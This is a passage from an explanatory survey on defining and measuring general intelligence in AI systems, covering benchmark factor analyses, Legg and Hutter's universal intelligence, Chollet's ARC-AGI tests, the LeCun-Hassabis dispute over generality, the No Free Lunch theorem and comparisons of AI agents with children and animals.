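Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of benchmarks, including video, computer games and office work. Across these benchmarks, the first component explained only about half of the variance. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and long tasks, so the second component probably reflects a company's priorities.

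Other evidence that a model can be good at one skill and weak at another is mixed. After subtracting the first component from his five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that improving at one skill makes models worse at another, but the subtraction itself produces most of the effect. The first component gave the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so subtracting it is close to subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must then be below it on at least one other, and this alone gives an average correlation of −0.25. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science were still positively correlated, at 0.59, as were simple arithmetic and programming, at 0.53.

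Hardy and colleagues found a more plausible trade-off. Models trained to follow instructions did better on the specific factor for following instructions, but tended to do worse on the one for MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. The effect on the MuSR factor varied a good deal between sets of questions.

Zhu tested whether extra factors improve prediction by hiding each of the four work benchmarks in turn and estimating its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement was too consistent to be chance with the statistical methods that predicted best, but with another family of methods the simple average did better than three factors. Three factors also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks, so the work benchmarks don't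 seem to measure a separate ability.

### Puzzles from the psychologist's clinic

Haznitrama and colleagues thought that ordinary benchmarks were too much alike to reveal basic abilities, so they adapted three psychological tests:

- In Raven's matrices, the model works out which pattern completes a grid.
- In a test of spatial working memory, it searches boxes for a hidden token without reopening boxes it has already ruled out.
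- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it has to discover a rule for matching cards, then notice when the rule changes without warning.

Ten models released by the end of 2025 took versions of the tests that used text, images or both. Their overall scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 ordinary benchmarks. For the image version of Raven's matrices, the correlation was only 0.09. GPT-5 got 28% of those puzzles right, while Qwen3-VL-235B, a Chinese model with a weaker general record, got 49%. Guessing would give 12.5%, and people average 81%.

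With only ten models, both correlations are very imprecise. The 95% intervals run from about 0.5 to 0.97 for the overall score and from −0.57 to 0.68 for the image puzzles. Several models also scored close to chance on the image puzzles, which would weaken any correlation. But the gap between text and images was consistent across the tests. On a version of the box search with images, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description. The description contained no new information about the boxes, so the model had trouble getting that information from the picture.

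People scored 0.90 on the box search when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see a list of them. Several models scored close to zero on the hardest image version even though they always had the list, so they had trouble with a different part of the task. People and models could therefore get similar totals on such a test for different reasons.

The text version of the matrices bears on whether the AI general factor is achievement or intelligence. A computer program generated the puzzles from strings of letters and symbols, so the models could not have memorised the answers. GPT-5 solved 54% of the multiple-choice puzzles, while nine people averaged 43%. This counts against the view that models can only repeat what they have learnt, though their training may have included many similar puzzles. The overall correlation of 0.86 also suggests that models that do well on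 tests of knowledge tend to do well on unfamiliar problems. "Achievement" is a fair name for what most of the benchmarks measure, but it seems too narrow for everything that correlates with the factor.

### What the factor could mean

Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The contingent world resembles Thomson's model, except that the separate abilities are correlated because of how a company spends its budget.

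The second component is slight evidence for the contingent view, since Claude's strength at long tasks did not make it equally strong at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks the money that developers spend on specialised training data is better evidence. If skill at one task transferred easily to others, developers would have less reason to buy separate data for each industry. Even then, they might buy it because a little extra skill in one industry is worth a lot.

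More computing power could also explain the correlations. It lets developers train larger models on more text, which could raise many separate skills or one general capacity. If computing power were the whole explanation, the correlations should disappear among models that used the same amount. Kearns's remaining correlation of 0.48 suggests they would not, but size is only a rough guide to computing power, because developers can train a small model for a long time. Zhu had computing power figures for only 58 of the models, and allowing for computing power as well as release date did not weaken the factor further.

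Shared training data could work in a similar way. A collection of internet text contains law, chemistry and programming, so a model that absorbs more of it will improve at all three, even if it learns them separately. To test this, researchers could train models of the same size on different mixtures of text. If the skills are separate, leaving out most of the chemistry should lower chemistry scores and little else. Epoch AI also suggests finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into the training data and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. But outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

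The choice of models could also account for much of the factor's size. Researchers can test this by repeating the analysis on models of similar date, size and overall ability. If the correlations fall but stay positive, as they did after Krakauer's adjustment for date, the variation among the sampled models explains only part of them. Each comparison would need far more than seven models, and researchers should count closely related models as one.

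A common mechanism inside each model is the hardest possibility to establish from scores, but models allow experiments that nobody could do on people. A researcher can copy a model, train one copy further on mathematics alone, and test both copies on law, medicine and programming. If training on mathematics improves a general capacity, the trained copy should gain on the other tests too, roughly in proportion to their loadings. If it improves only mathematics and closely related skills, the contingent view is closer to the truth. The result may depend on the stage of training, since a model that has learnt very little has more to gain from almost any material.

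Kearns suggests intervening on the circuits that researchers have linked to particular capabilities. Switching off parts of a model and retesting it would show whether the same parts matter for many benchmarks. If they do, they might be part of a shared capacity to reason, or they might only do something more basic that every benchmark requires, such as reading the question.

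## Defining generality for a single agent

A general factor describes only differences within a group, so some computer scientists have tried to define general intelligence for a single agent (anything that acts, such as an animal, a person or a program). They have to choose which tasks to include and how much weight to give each one, and they disagree mostly about those two choices.

### Universal intelligence

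The most ambitious definition covers every task that a computer could present. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced experts' informal definitions to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be a game, a maze or a job. When the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent isn't told the goal, so it has to work out what brings rewards, as a dog does when a trainer hands out treats.

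In one example, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

The formal definition adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
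- *μ* is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A long random string has high complexity.

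Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

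Suppose there are only two environments, chess and an alternation game that rewards the agent whenever it does something different from last time. Real programs would be much longer, but say the shortest program is 2 bits for the alternation game and 5 bits for chess, so the weights are 1/4 and 1/32.

| Agent | Alternation (weight 1/4) | Chess (weight 1/32) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 |
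| Chess program | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.053 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or 0.228. The chess program is just as good at its own game, but that game has little weight. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because the simpler program is useful in many environments and Deep Blue is useful in only one.

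AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that could have produced what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score. Much of the human brain processes information from the senses, so some learning programs might score higher than people across all computable environments. If they did, one might reasonably doubt that the formula measures what people mean by intelligence.

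### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter call the computer they use to measure complexity the reference machine. If its designers had built in the rules of chess, as calculators have a built-in square root, chess might take 2 bits and the alternation game 5. The two games' weights in the example would then swap, and the chess program would score 0.228 and the learner 0.053, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

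The choice of machine can greatly change the weights in the formula, even though it has a limited effect on measured complexity. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with the help of a translator program, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to any measure of complexity. That limit is good enough for telling whether a string takes a thousand bits or a million. But the weights are powers of two, so an extra 10 bits divides a weight by about 1,000.

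In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much the choice of weights can distort an agent's score. In one of their environments, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever. They chose weights that give this environment 99.9% of the total. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores more than 0.999, and any other agent scores less than 0.001, however clever it is afterwards. The other environments are still included, but each has lost a factor of 1,000 in weight, which is equivalent to making its shortest program only about 10 bits longer.

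With constructions like this, Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can score close to the minimum and that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum. AIXI also gets its initial expectations from a reference machine. If it starts out almost certain that leaving a fixed routine leads to hell, it will keep to the routine as long as the rewards are tolerable, and never find out that it was wrong. Leike and Hutter concluded that intelligence in this sense is entirely subjective, because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

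Their machines are deliberately perverse, as they acknowledge, but excluding such machines would require a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. Researchers could agree on an ordinary programming language, and with most such languages a broad learner would probably rank above Deep Blue. But the ranking of two agents that were broad in different ways might depend on the language chosen, and those are the cases where a measure would be most useful.

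Favouring simple environments is a problem even with a sensible machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, about the size of 13 characters of text, yet the simpler ones determine almost the entire score. An agent's ability to find fruit in a forest or a red cup in a kitchen would therefore hardly affect its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

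No one can calculate the score exactly, either. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Any real test can also use only a finite sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a practical substitute. Legg and Hutter compare the problem to that of randomness, which mathematicians can define precisely although they can't check a sequence for every possible pattern. The comparison is a fair defence of the formula as a definition.

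### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence. With enough training examples or hand-written rules, developers can make a system very good at almost any fixed task while it remains unable to do anything else. In the extreme case, a table with the answer to every question on a test would get full marks.

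People can acquire skill in the same way. Two students might both get 90% in a Portuguese exam, one after three months of classes and the other after a childhood in Lisbon. Their marks show that they know equal amounts of Portuguese, but not which of them is better at learning languages.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. What matters is how much it achieves with its priors, which are what it knows at the start, and its experience, which is what it then learns about the task. For a system that reaches a given level of skill at one task, the core of his formula is

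generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples leave the system to work out. Generalisation difficulty, priors and experience are all measured relative to the information in a full solution. Suppose two systems master the same game, each with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2, so its efficiency is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The other needs 1.1, so its efficiency is 0.6/(0.1 + 1.1), or 0.5. The first system is four times as efficient at learning the game, even though both end up equally skilled at it.

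The full formula averages such ratios over many tasks. Chollet also used Kolmogorov complexity to define these quantities, so this score is no easier to calculate exactly than universal intelligence. But his definition suggests a simpler kind of test, in which one tries to make priors and experience the same for everyone instead of measuring them.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's first test of this kind is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the person or program has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles should require no priors except ideas about objects and basic geometry, similar to those that core-knowledge theories attribute to infants. The only relevant experience should be the few examples, since every puzzle has its own rule. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format,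 but its puzzles often combine several rules. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

AI systems scored poorly on the tests for several years. In 2020 the winner of a competition on ARC-AGI-1 solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores rose quickly from late 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering.

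The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) suggests that part of this improvement came from training data. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. As evidence, the Foundation cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. Its experience therefore went beyond the examples it was given, and had evidently included such puzzles, although not necessarily these ones, which were private.

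The Foundation's answer was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, released in March 2026. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has at most seven kinds of action, and must discover both the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar objects. To check that two games were different, they applied the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity by looking for a single program that could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

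The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number that people needed on their first attempt. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Counting actions matters because methodical trial and error can solve many levels. The agent in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) kept track of the screens it had reached and tried new actions systematically. It learnt nothing in the usual sense, but it typically solved 30 of the 52 levels in an early version of the test.

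In March the best AI model scored 0.51%. The best score rose to 7.78% by July, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with a provider adapter. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With a provider adapter, the company's software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, with standard-setup scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

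| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Claude is behind GPT-6.2 with the adapters but 11 points ahead without them, so even the ranking depends on whether the memory software counts as part of the agent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a similar effect with GPT-5.6. A person would also do worse at a long game after forgetting most of their earlier reasoning, so the adapter scores are probably the fairer comparison with people. The standard scores are better for comparing models under the same conditions.

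Costs vary even more than scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the whole set of games cost about $26,000 for the 62.7% result and $19,000 for the 99.9% result. In the standard setup, the model cost more when it reasoned less, because it needed many more actions. At medium effort, it scored 38.6% for $48,000. A system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* scored 100% on the public games for $2,986.

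The earlier versions can be far cheaper to attempt. Entries in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition have had to run on a small budget, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the puzzles themselves. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but just 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, with the help of pattern-matchers they had built in.

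In Chollet's terms, Vakde's model may be more efficient than a leading model that scores twice as high, because it had so little experience. Case and Danger's program also had little experience, but it started with useful priors, so some of its skill came from its programmers. Comparing the three properly would require a single scale for rules written by programmers, months of training on internet text and a few example grids, and nobody has made one.

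For the same reason, ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of what Chollet defined. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, which many critics had thought language models could not do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but the number of actions leaves out the model's training and its reasoning between actions, as well as the human testers' childhoods and the evolution of their brains.

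The versions of the ARC-AGI test differ in which abilities they measure, not only in difficulty. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Working out a rule from examples is evidently not enough for the third version, where the player also has to decide what to try and what to aim for. ARC Prize is developing a fourth version, planned for early 2027, to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

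### Efficient optimisation across domains

Another definition is common among the rationalists, a loose community of writers on reasoning and AI, many of whom post on the website LessWrong. In 2008 LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, described intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, where optimising means steering the world towards outcomes one prefers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can learn to build both, and so optimises across more domains.

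Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation in bits. The number of bits is how many times one must halve the set of all possible outcomes to get down to the number that are at least as good as the agent's. An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 is worth 10 bits. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so solving it is worth 65 bits. The word "efficient" in his definition excludes processes such as natural selection, which produced the eye but took millions of generations. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the idea in 2013 as optimisation power divided by the resources used.

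The definition is better than a list of skills because it applies to any agent with preferences and doesn't penalise unfamiliar methods. But it doesn't specify the domains or their weights, so it can't be used to rank a chimpanzee against an AI model. It also doesn't specify how to weigh time, energy and computing power against each other. The number of bits depends on how outcomes are counted, which is easy for a cube but not for a career or a war.

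Taken literally, the division also gives odd results. A thermostat that picks the better of two settings achieves one bit for perhaps a joule of energy. An engineer who finds a one-in-a-billion bridge design achieves 30 bits but uses about 8 million joules a day to stay alive, so the thermostat would be far more intelligent. Muehlhauser meant the ratio only as a working definition, but any usable version would have to specify how much a difficult result is worth compared with an easy one, and whether the resources used in training and evolution count. If they don't, an agent can appear efficient because the ratio leaves out the resources that produced its knowledge.

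### The claim that nothing is general

Some researchers think there is nothing to define. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that general intelligence is a mistaken goal for AI because no intelligence, including human intelligence, is general. Its co-authors include Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

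They argue that evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world. Walking feels easier than chess because our ancestors needed to walk and did not need to play chess, yet chess is much easier for a computer. People therefore wrongly assume that the tasks they evolved to do, plus a few they can learn with effort, are the whole range of possible tasks. They consider it circular to call human intelligence general, because this judges humans by a standard based on the human range.

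Goldfeder and colleagues also answer the objection that people can specialise in anything, even if they are not born able to do it. They point to Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. Carlsen represents the limit of human adaptation to chess, yet ordinary computers play far better. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. In a podcast quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun explained that people lack the memory and speed to search through many possible sequences of moves.

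They argue that nothing else could be general either, citing the No Free Lunch theorem, which they state as the principle that no single method works best for every problem. They also argue that an agent that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a specialist will beat it.

They conclude from these premises that the usual definitions fail, because those that cover all computable tasks are not feasible and those that cover only human tasks are not really about generality.

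The chess example shows a limit on people's capability, not on their generality. The best human is weak at chess compared with a computer, but people can still learn the game. A person who reaches a moderate standard at chess, plumbing, surgery and Portuguese has broad ability, even if a specialised machine beats them at each one.

Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as a scale, so an agent can be measured on it without doing well in all computable environments. Their definition therefore also withstands Goldfeder and colleagues' objection that it is not feasible because no finite agent could do well in all of them. Similarly, thermometers work even though nobody can cool an object to absolute zero.

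### The No Free Lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorem in 1997. Let *X* be a finite set of possible solutions and *Y* a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function *f* that assigns a score to every solution. A search method tries solutions one at a time without repeating any, and can use the scores so far to choose the next. For any two methods *a* and *b*, any number of tries *m* and any sequence of scores *d*, the theorem states that

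Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

where *P* is the probability of seeing that sequence and the sum covers every possible function from *X* to *Y*. Two methods that produce the same sequences equally often must have the same average performance, however one judges performance from the scores.

An example with three boxes, each of which may contain a prize, shows why. There are eight possible arrangements. A player who may open two boxes will find at least one prize in six of the eight, whichever two they choose. A plan that uses what the player sees, such as opening box 2 if box 1 has a prize and box 3 if it doesn't, also succeeds in six. It can't do better because the contents of the opened box give no information about the others. For example, exactly half of the arrangements with a prize in box 1 also have one in box 2.

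If boxes 1 and 2 either both have a prize or are both empty, only four arrangements remain. A player who opens boxes 1 and 2 finds a prize in two of them, but one who opens boxes 1 and 3 finds a prize in three. One method can therefore beat another when the problems have some structure.

The theorem therefore depends on giving all possible problems equal weight, and almost all possible problems have no structure. With 100 boxes there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements. Fewer than 2⁸⁰ programs are shorter than 80 bits, so fewer than one arrangement in a million has a description that short. The uniform average is almost entirely over noise, where nothing an agent learns about one part helps with another. The problems that animals, children and AI systems meet do have structure. For example, food tends to grow where it grew last year, and tomorrow's sentences follow the same grammar as today's.

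Legg and Hutter make nearly the opposite choice, giving far more weight to simple environments than to complex ones. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to their formula, and some agents score higher than others. But the theorem does explain why their critics pay so much attention to the weights, since no agent is better than any other unless one assumes something about which problems are likely.

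Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that better performance requires a good match between a method and its problems, but this doesn't imply that a specialist must beat a generalist. A method could suit a very wide class of problems, such as all those with reasonably short descriptions, and do badly only on noise. Their argument about energy has a similar gap. It assumes that effort spent on one task is lost to the others, but learning to read helps with law, chemistry and cooking. As they acknowledge, training an AI model on several tasks can improve its performance when the tasks have something in common and harm it when they compete. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is larger, because the answer doesn't follow from the theorem.

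### General or universal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly accused LeCun in December 2025 of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, The Decoder reports. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he thinks a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. He also took a different lesson from chess than LeCun did, finding it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

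Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither kind of intelligence, so they have not confused the two ideas. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, which they doubt, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. People feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Part of this dispute is over what "general" means. Hassabis agrees that nothing finite is general if the word means able to do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which makes people general if the word means able to learn a very wide range of things. Choosing one meaning over the other would not change the result either side expects from any experiment.

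Both sides also rely on an argument that is too weak for their purpose. Hassabis's appeal to computability sets a low bar, because very simple machines can run any program if they have unlimited memory, yet they learn nothing by themselves. An agent may be able to follow a program without being able to find the right one. Assuming "enough time" also ignores most of what makes one mind more able than another. A person could carry out a chess program's instructions with pencil and paper, but if the program examined a million positions before each move, a single move would take almost two years at one position a minute.

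The fraction of all possible functions that an agent can learn is no better as a measure of generality. It is close to zero for a person, an ant and every AI system that anyone will ever build, so it can't distinguish a broad mind from a narrow one. Most of the functions an agent can't learn are also noise, and failing to learn noise is hardly a limitation.

Researchers still disagree about how to build AI. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse at each than a specialist would, unless it is internally divided into specialised parts. Hassabis expects broad systems to keep learning new things. Researchers could test these expectations by giving a broad system and a set of specialists the same total data and computing power, then comparing them on familiar and new tasks. Each side could be right about some tasks, particularly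 if specialists do better where data are plentiful and generalists do better where data are scarce.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as a replacement goal. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. The measure is how fast the system acquires new skills.

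The proposal rejects generality but still requires a lot of it. A system that could learn to beat people at everything they do, and then go further, would meet most existing definitions of artificial general intelligence. Unlike those definitions, the proposal only requires that the system be able to learn each task, not that it can already do them all.

They acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's, but object to calling such a system general and to using human performance as the benchmark. Learning speed alone also measures less than Chollet's ratio. A system trained on a million similar games will pick up the next one quickly, whatever its ability to learn from scratch, so a developer can raise its speed with more training data, just as with skill. The definition covers only tasks with "utility", which they leave undefined, though they suggest that others could use economic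 value or agreement in society.

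## Giving animals, children and machines the same tests

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence or learning efficiency, so researchers who want to compare different kinds of mind usually give them the same tests. A shared test gives a shared scale only if it has measurement invariance, and the dispute over apes and children shows how hard that is to establish even for close relatives. Part of the difficulty is that animals have different bodies and most AI systems have none. Shevlin and colleagues point out that the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises itself, suits only species that see well, and that a bird or a dolphin has to use its mouth for tool tasks that an ape does by hand.

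### The Animal-AI environment

Animal-AI, released in 2019, gives machines a simulated body, a ball-shaped agent that looks for food in a square arena with video-game physics. Green and yellow spheres earn points, red spheres and red patches of floor end the attempt in failure, and the agent loses points over time. Researchers used walls, ramps, transparent barriers and movable blocks to recreate 300 tasks, nearly all from animal experiments. According to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), the platform could also help researchers distinguish abilities that occur together in animals but may occur separately in AI.

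Developers entered about 60 agents in a competition that year. Most had been trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards. The agents could practise in the arena with all its objects, but neither they nor their developers saw the test tasks in advance.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 AI agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 tasks, four from each of ten levels. The children played at home with the arrow keys, after a two-minute video and some practice rounds. They had twice as long per task as the agents, because people take time to react. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%. The two groups did about equally well on the first two levels, which involve going to visible food and choosing the better reward. The children did significantly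 better on the other eight, although both groups struggled with tool use.

The agents' mistakes suggest that many agents had learnt shortcuts. Changing only the colours of the walls, floor and ceiling significantly affected the agents' scores on a simple navigation task, but not the children's. The winning agent, Trrrrr, could get around a Y-shaped fence to reach food inside it, but failed when it started inside the fence and the food was at the tip.

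Trrrrr and another agent, ironbar, had almost identical overall scores, higher than those of 22% of the children. The table shows the percentage of children each agent matched in this way on each level:

| Level | What the agent has to do | ironbar | Trrrrr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to food in an open arena | 97 | 46 |
| 2 | Choose the better reward | 38 | 72 |
| 3 | Get around obstacles | 12 | 4 |
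| 4 | Avoid harmful areas | 79 | 75 |
| 5 | Work out where unseen food must be | 33 | 48 |
| 6 | Do earlier tasks in new colours | 1 | 18 |
| 7 | Keep going when the view goes dark | 62 | 74 |
| 8 | Remember food that has gone out of sight | 25 | 0 |
| 9 | Choose the larger number of rewards | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | Move objects to reach food | 32 | 21 |

Each level had four tasks, so the individual figures are rough, but an overall score of "22nd percentile" still describes neither agent well. Age made little difference to the children's scores and experience with joystick games mattered more, so the test partly measured practice at gaming.

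### Language models in the arena

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues gave the same 40 tasks to three language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture of the arena and wrote short commands, for example to turn 90 degrees or go forward ten steps. After the commands had run, it received another picture.

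The models solved some of the easiest tasks but few of the others, and the children did better throughout. Showing the models a worked example, to make up for the video the children saw, made no notable difference.

These results probably underestimate what the models understood about objects, because they were tested under limits that would lower a child's score too. A model that turned halfway round saw only the final view, so it could miss food to its side. Models often lined up with the food but walked slightly past it, and turning back used up some of the 30 sets of commands they were allowed per task. They also started each task afresh, whereas the children could learn from one task to the next.

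Nobody seems to have published results for newer models. GPT-6.2 and its rivals have since mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so they would very likely do better than the 2024 models. But those games use flat grids, so success at them doesn't show whether a model can judge distances or track a ball that rolls behind a wall.

### Pictures, analogies and causes

Tests with still pictures avoid the problem of steering. In *KiVA*, Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024) tested 42 children aged three to five on visual analogies. Each child saw an everyday object before and after a change, such as a rotation or the addition of a second copy. The child then said what kind of thing had changed and how, and picked the picture that showed the same change in a new object.

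The December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 did better than the children at recognising that an object had changed colour or rotated. It did worse than them when it had to apply a reflection or a change of number to a new object. Some models couldn't apply the rule to a new object even when the researchers told them what it was. A single accuracy score would not have shown which steps the models failed.

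*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 388 puzzles that need little language, such as following one line through a tangle, to compare AI models with people. In January the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while adults scored 94.1%. The Decoder reports scores of 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In a pilot study with children, only Gemini beat the three-year-olds, and it scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

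*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) had much better data on children, from 1,547 five- to twelve-year-olds in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Its six tasks covered mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, reasoning about other people's beliefs, completing patterns and mental rotation. In results published in June, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question correctly in one of the analyses. But every model scored close to chance on mental rotation, which requires telling a turned shape from its mirror image.

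*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study that tested causal learning in language models, using block machines like those that Gopnik's preschoolers had understood faster than adults. The models reliably worked out the rule when any one of several blocks was enough to activate the machine, but failed when it needed two at once. Adults have the same bias, so the models' errors on this task resembled those of adults.

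All these models are older than GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, and it is unclear whether the newest ones have closed the gaps. Models struggled with reflection and rotation in both 2024 and June 2026, which suggests that progress there was slow. But models mastered ARC-AGI-3 within months of failing it, so a weakness reported in June may already be gone.

### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

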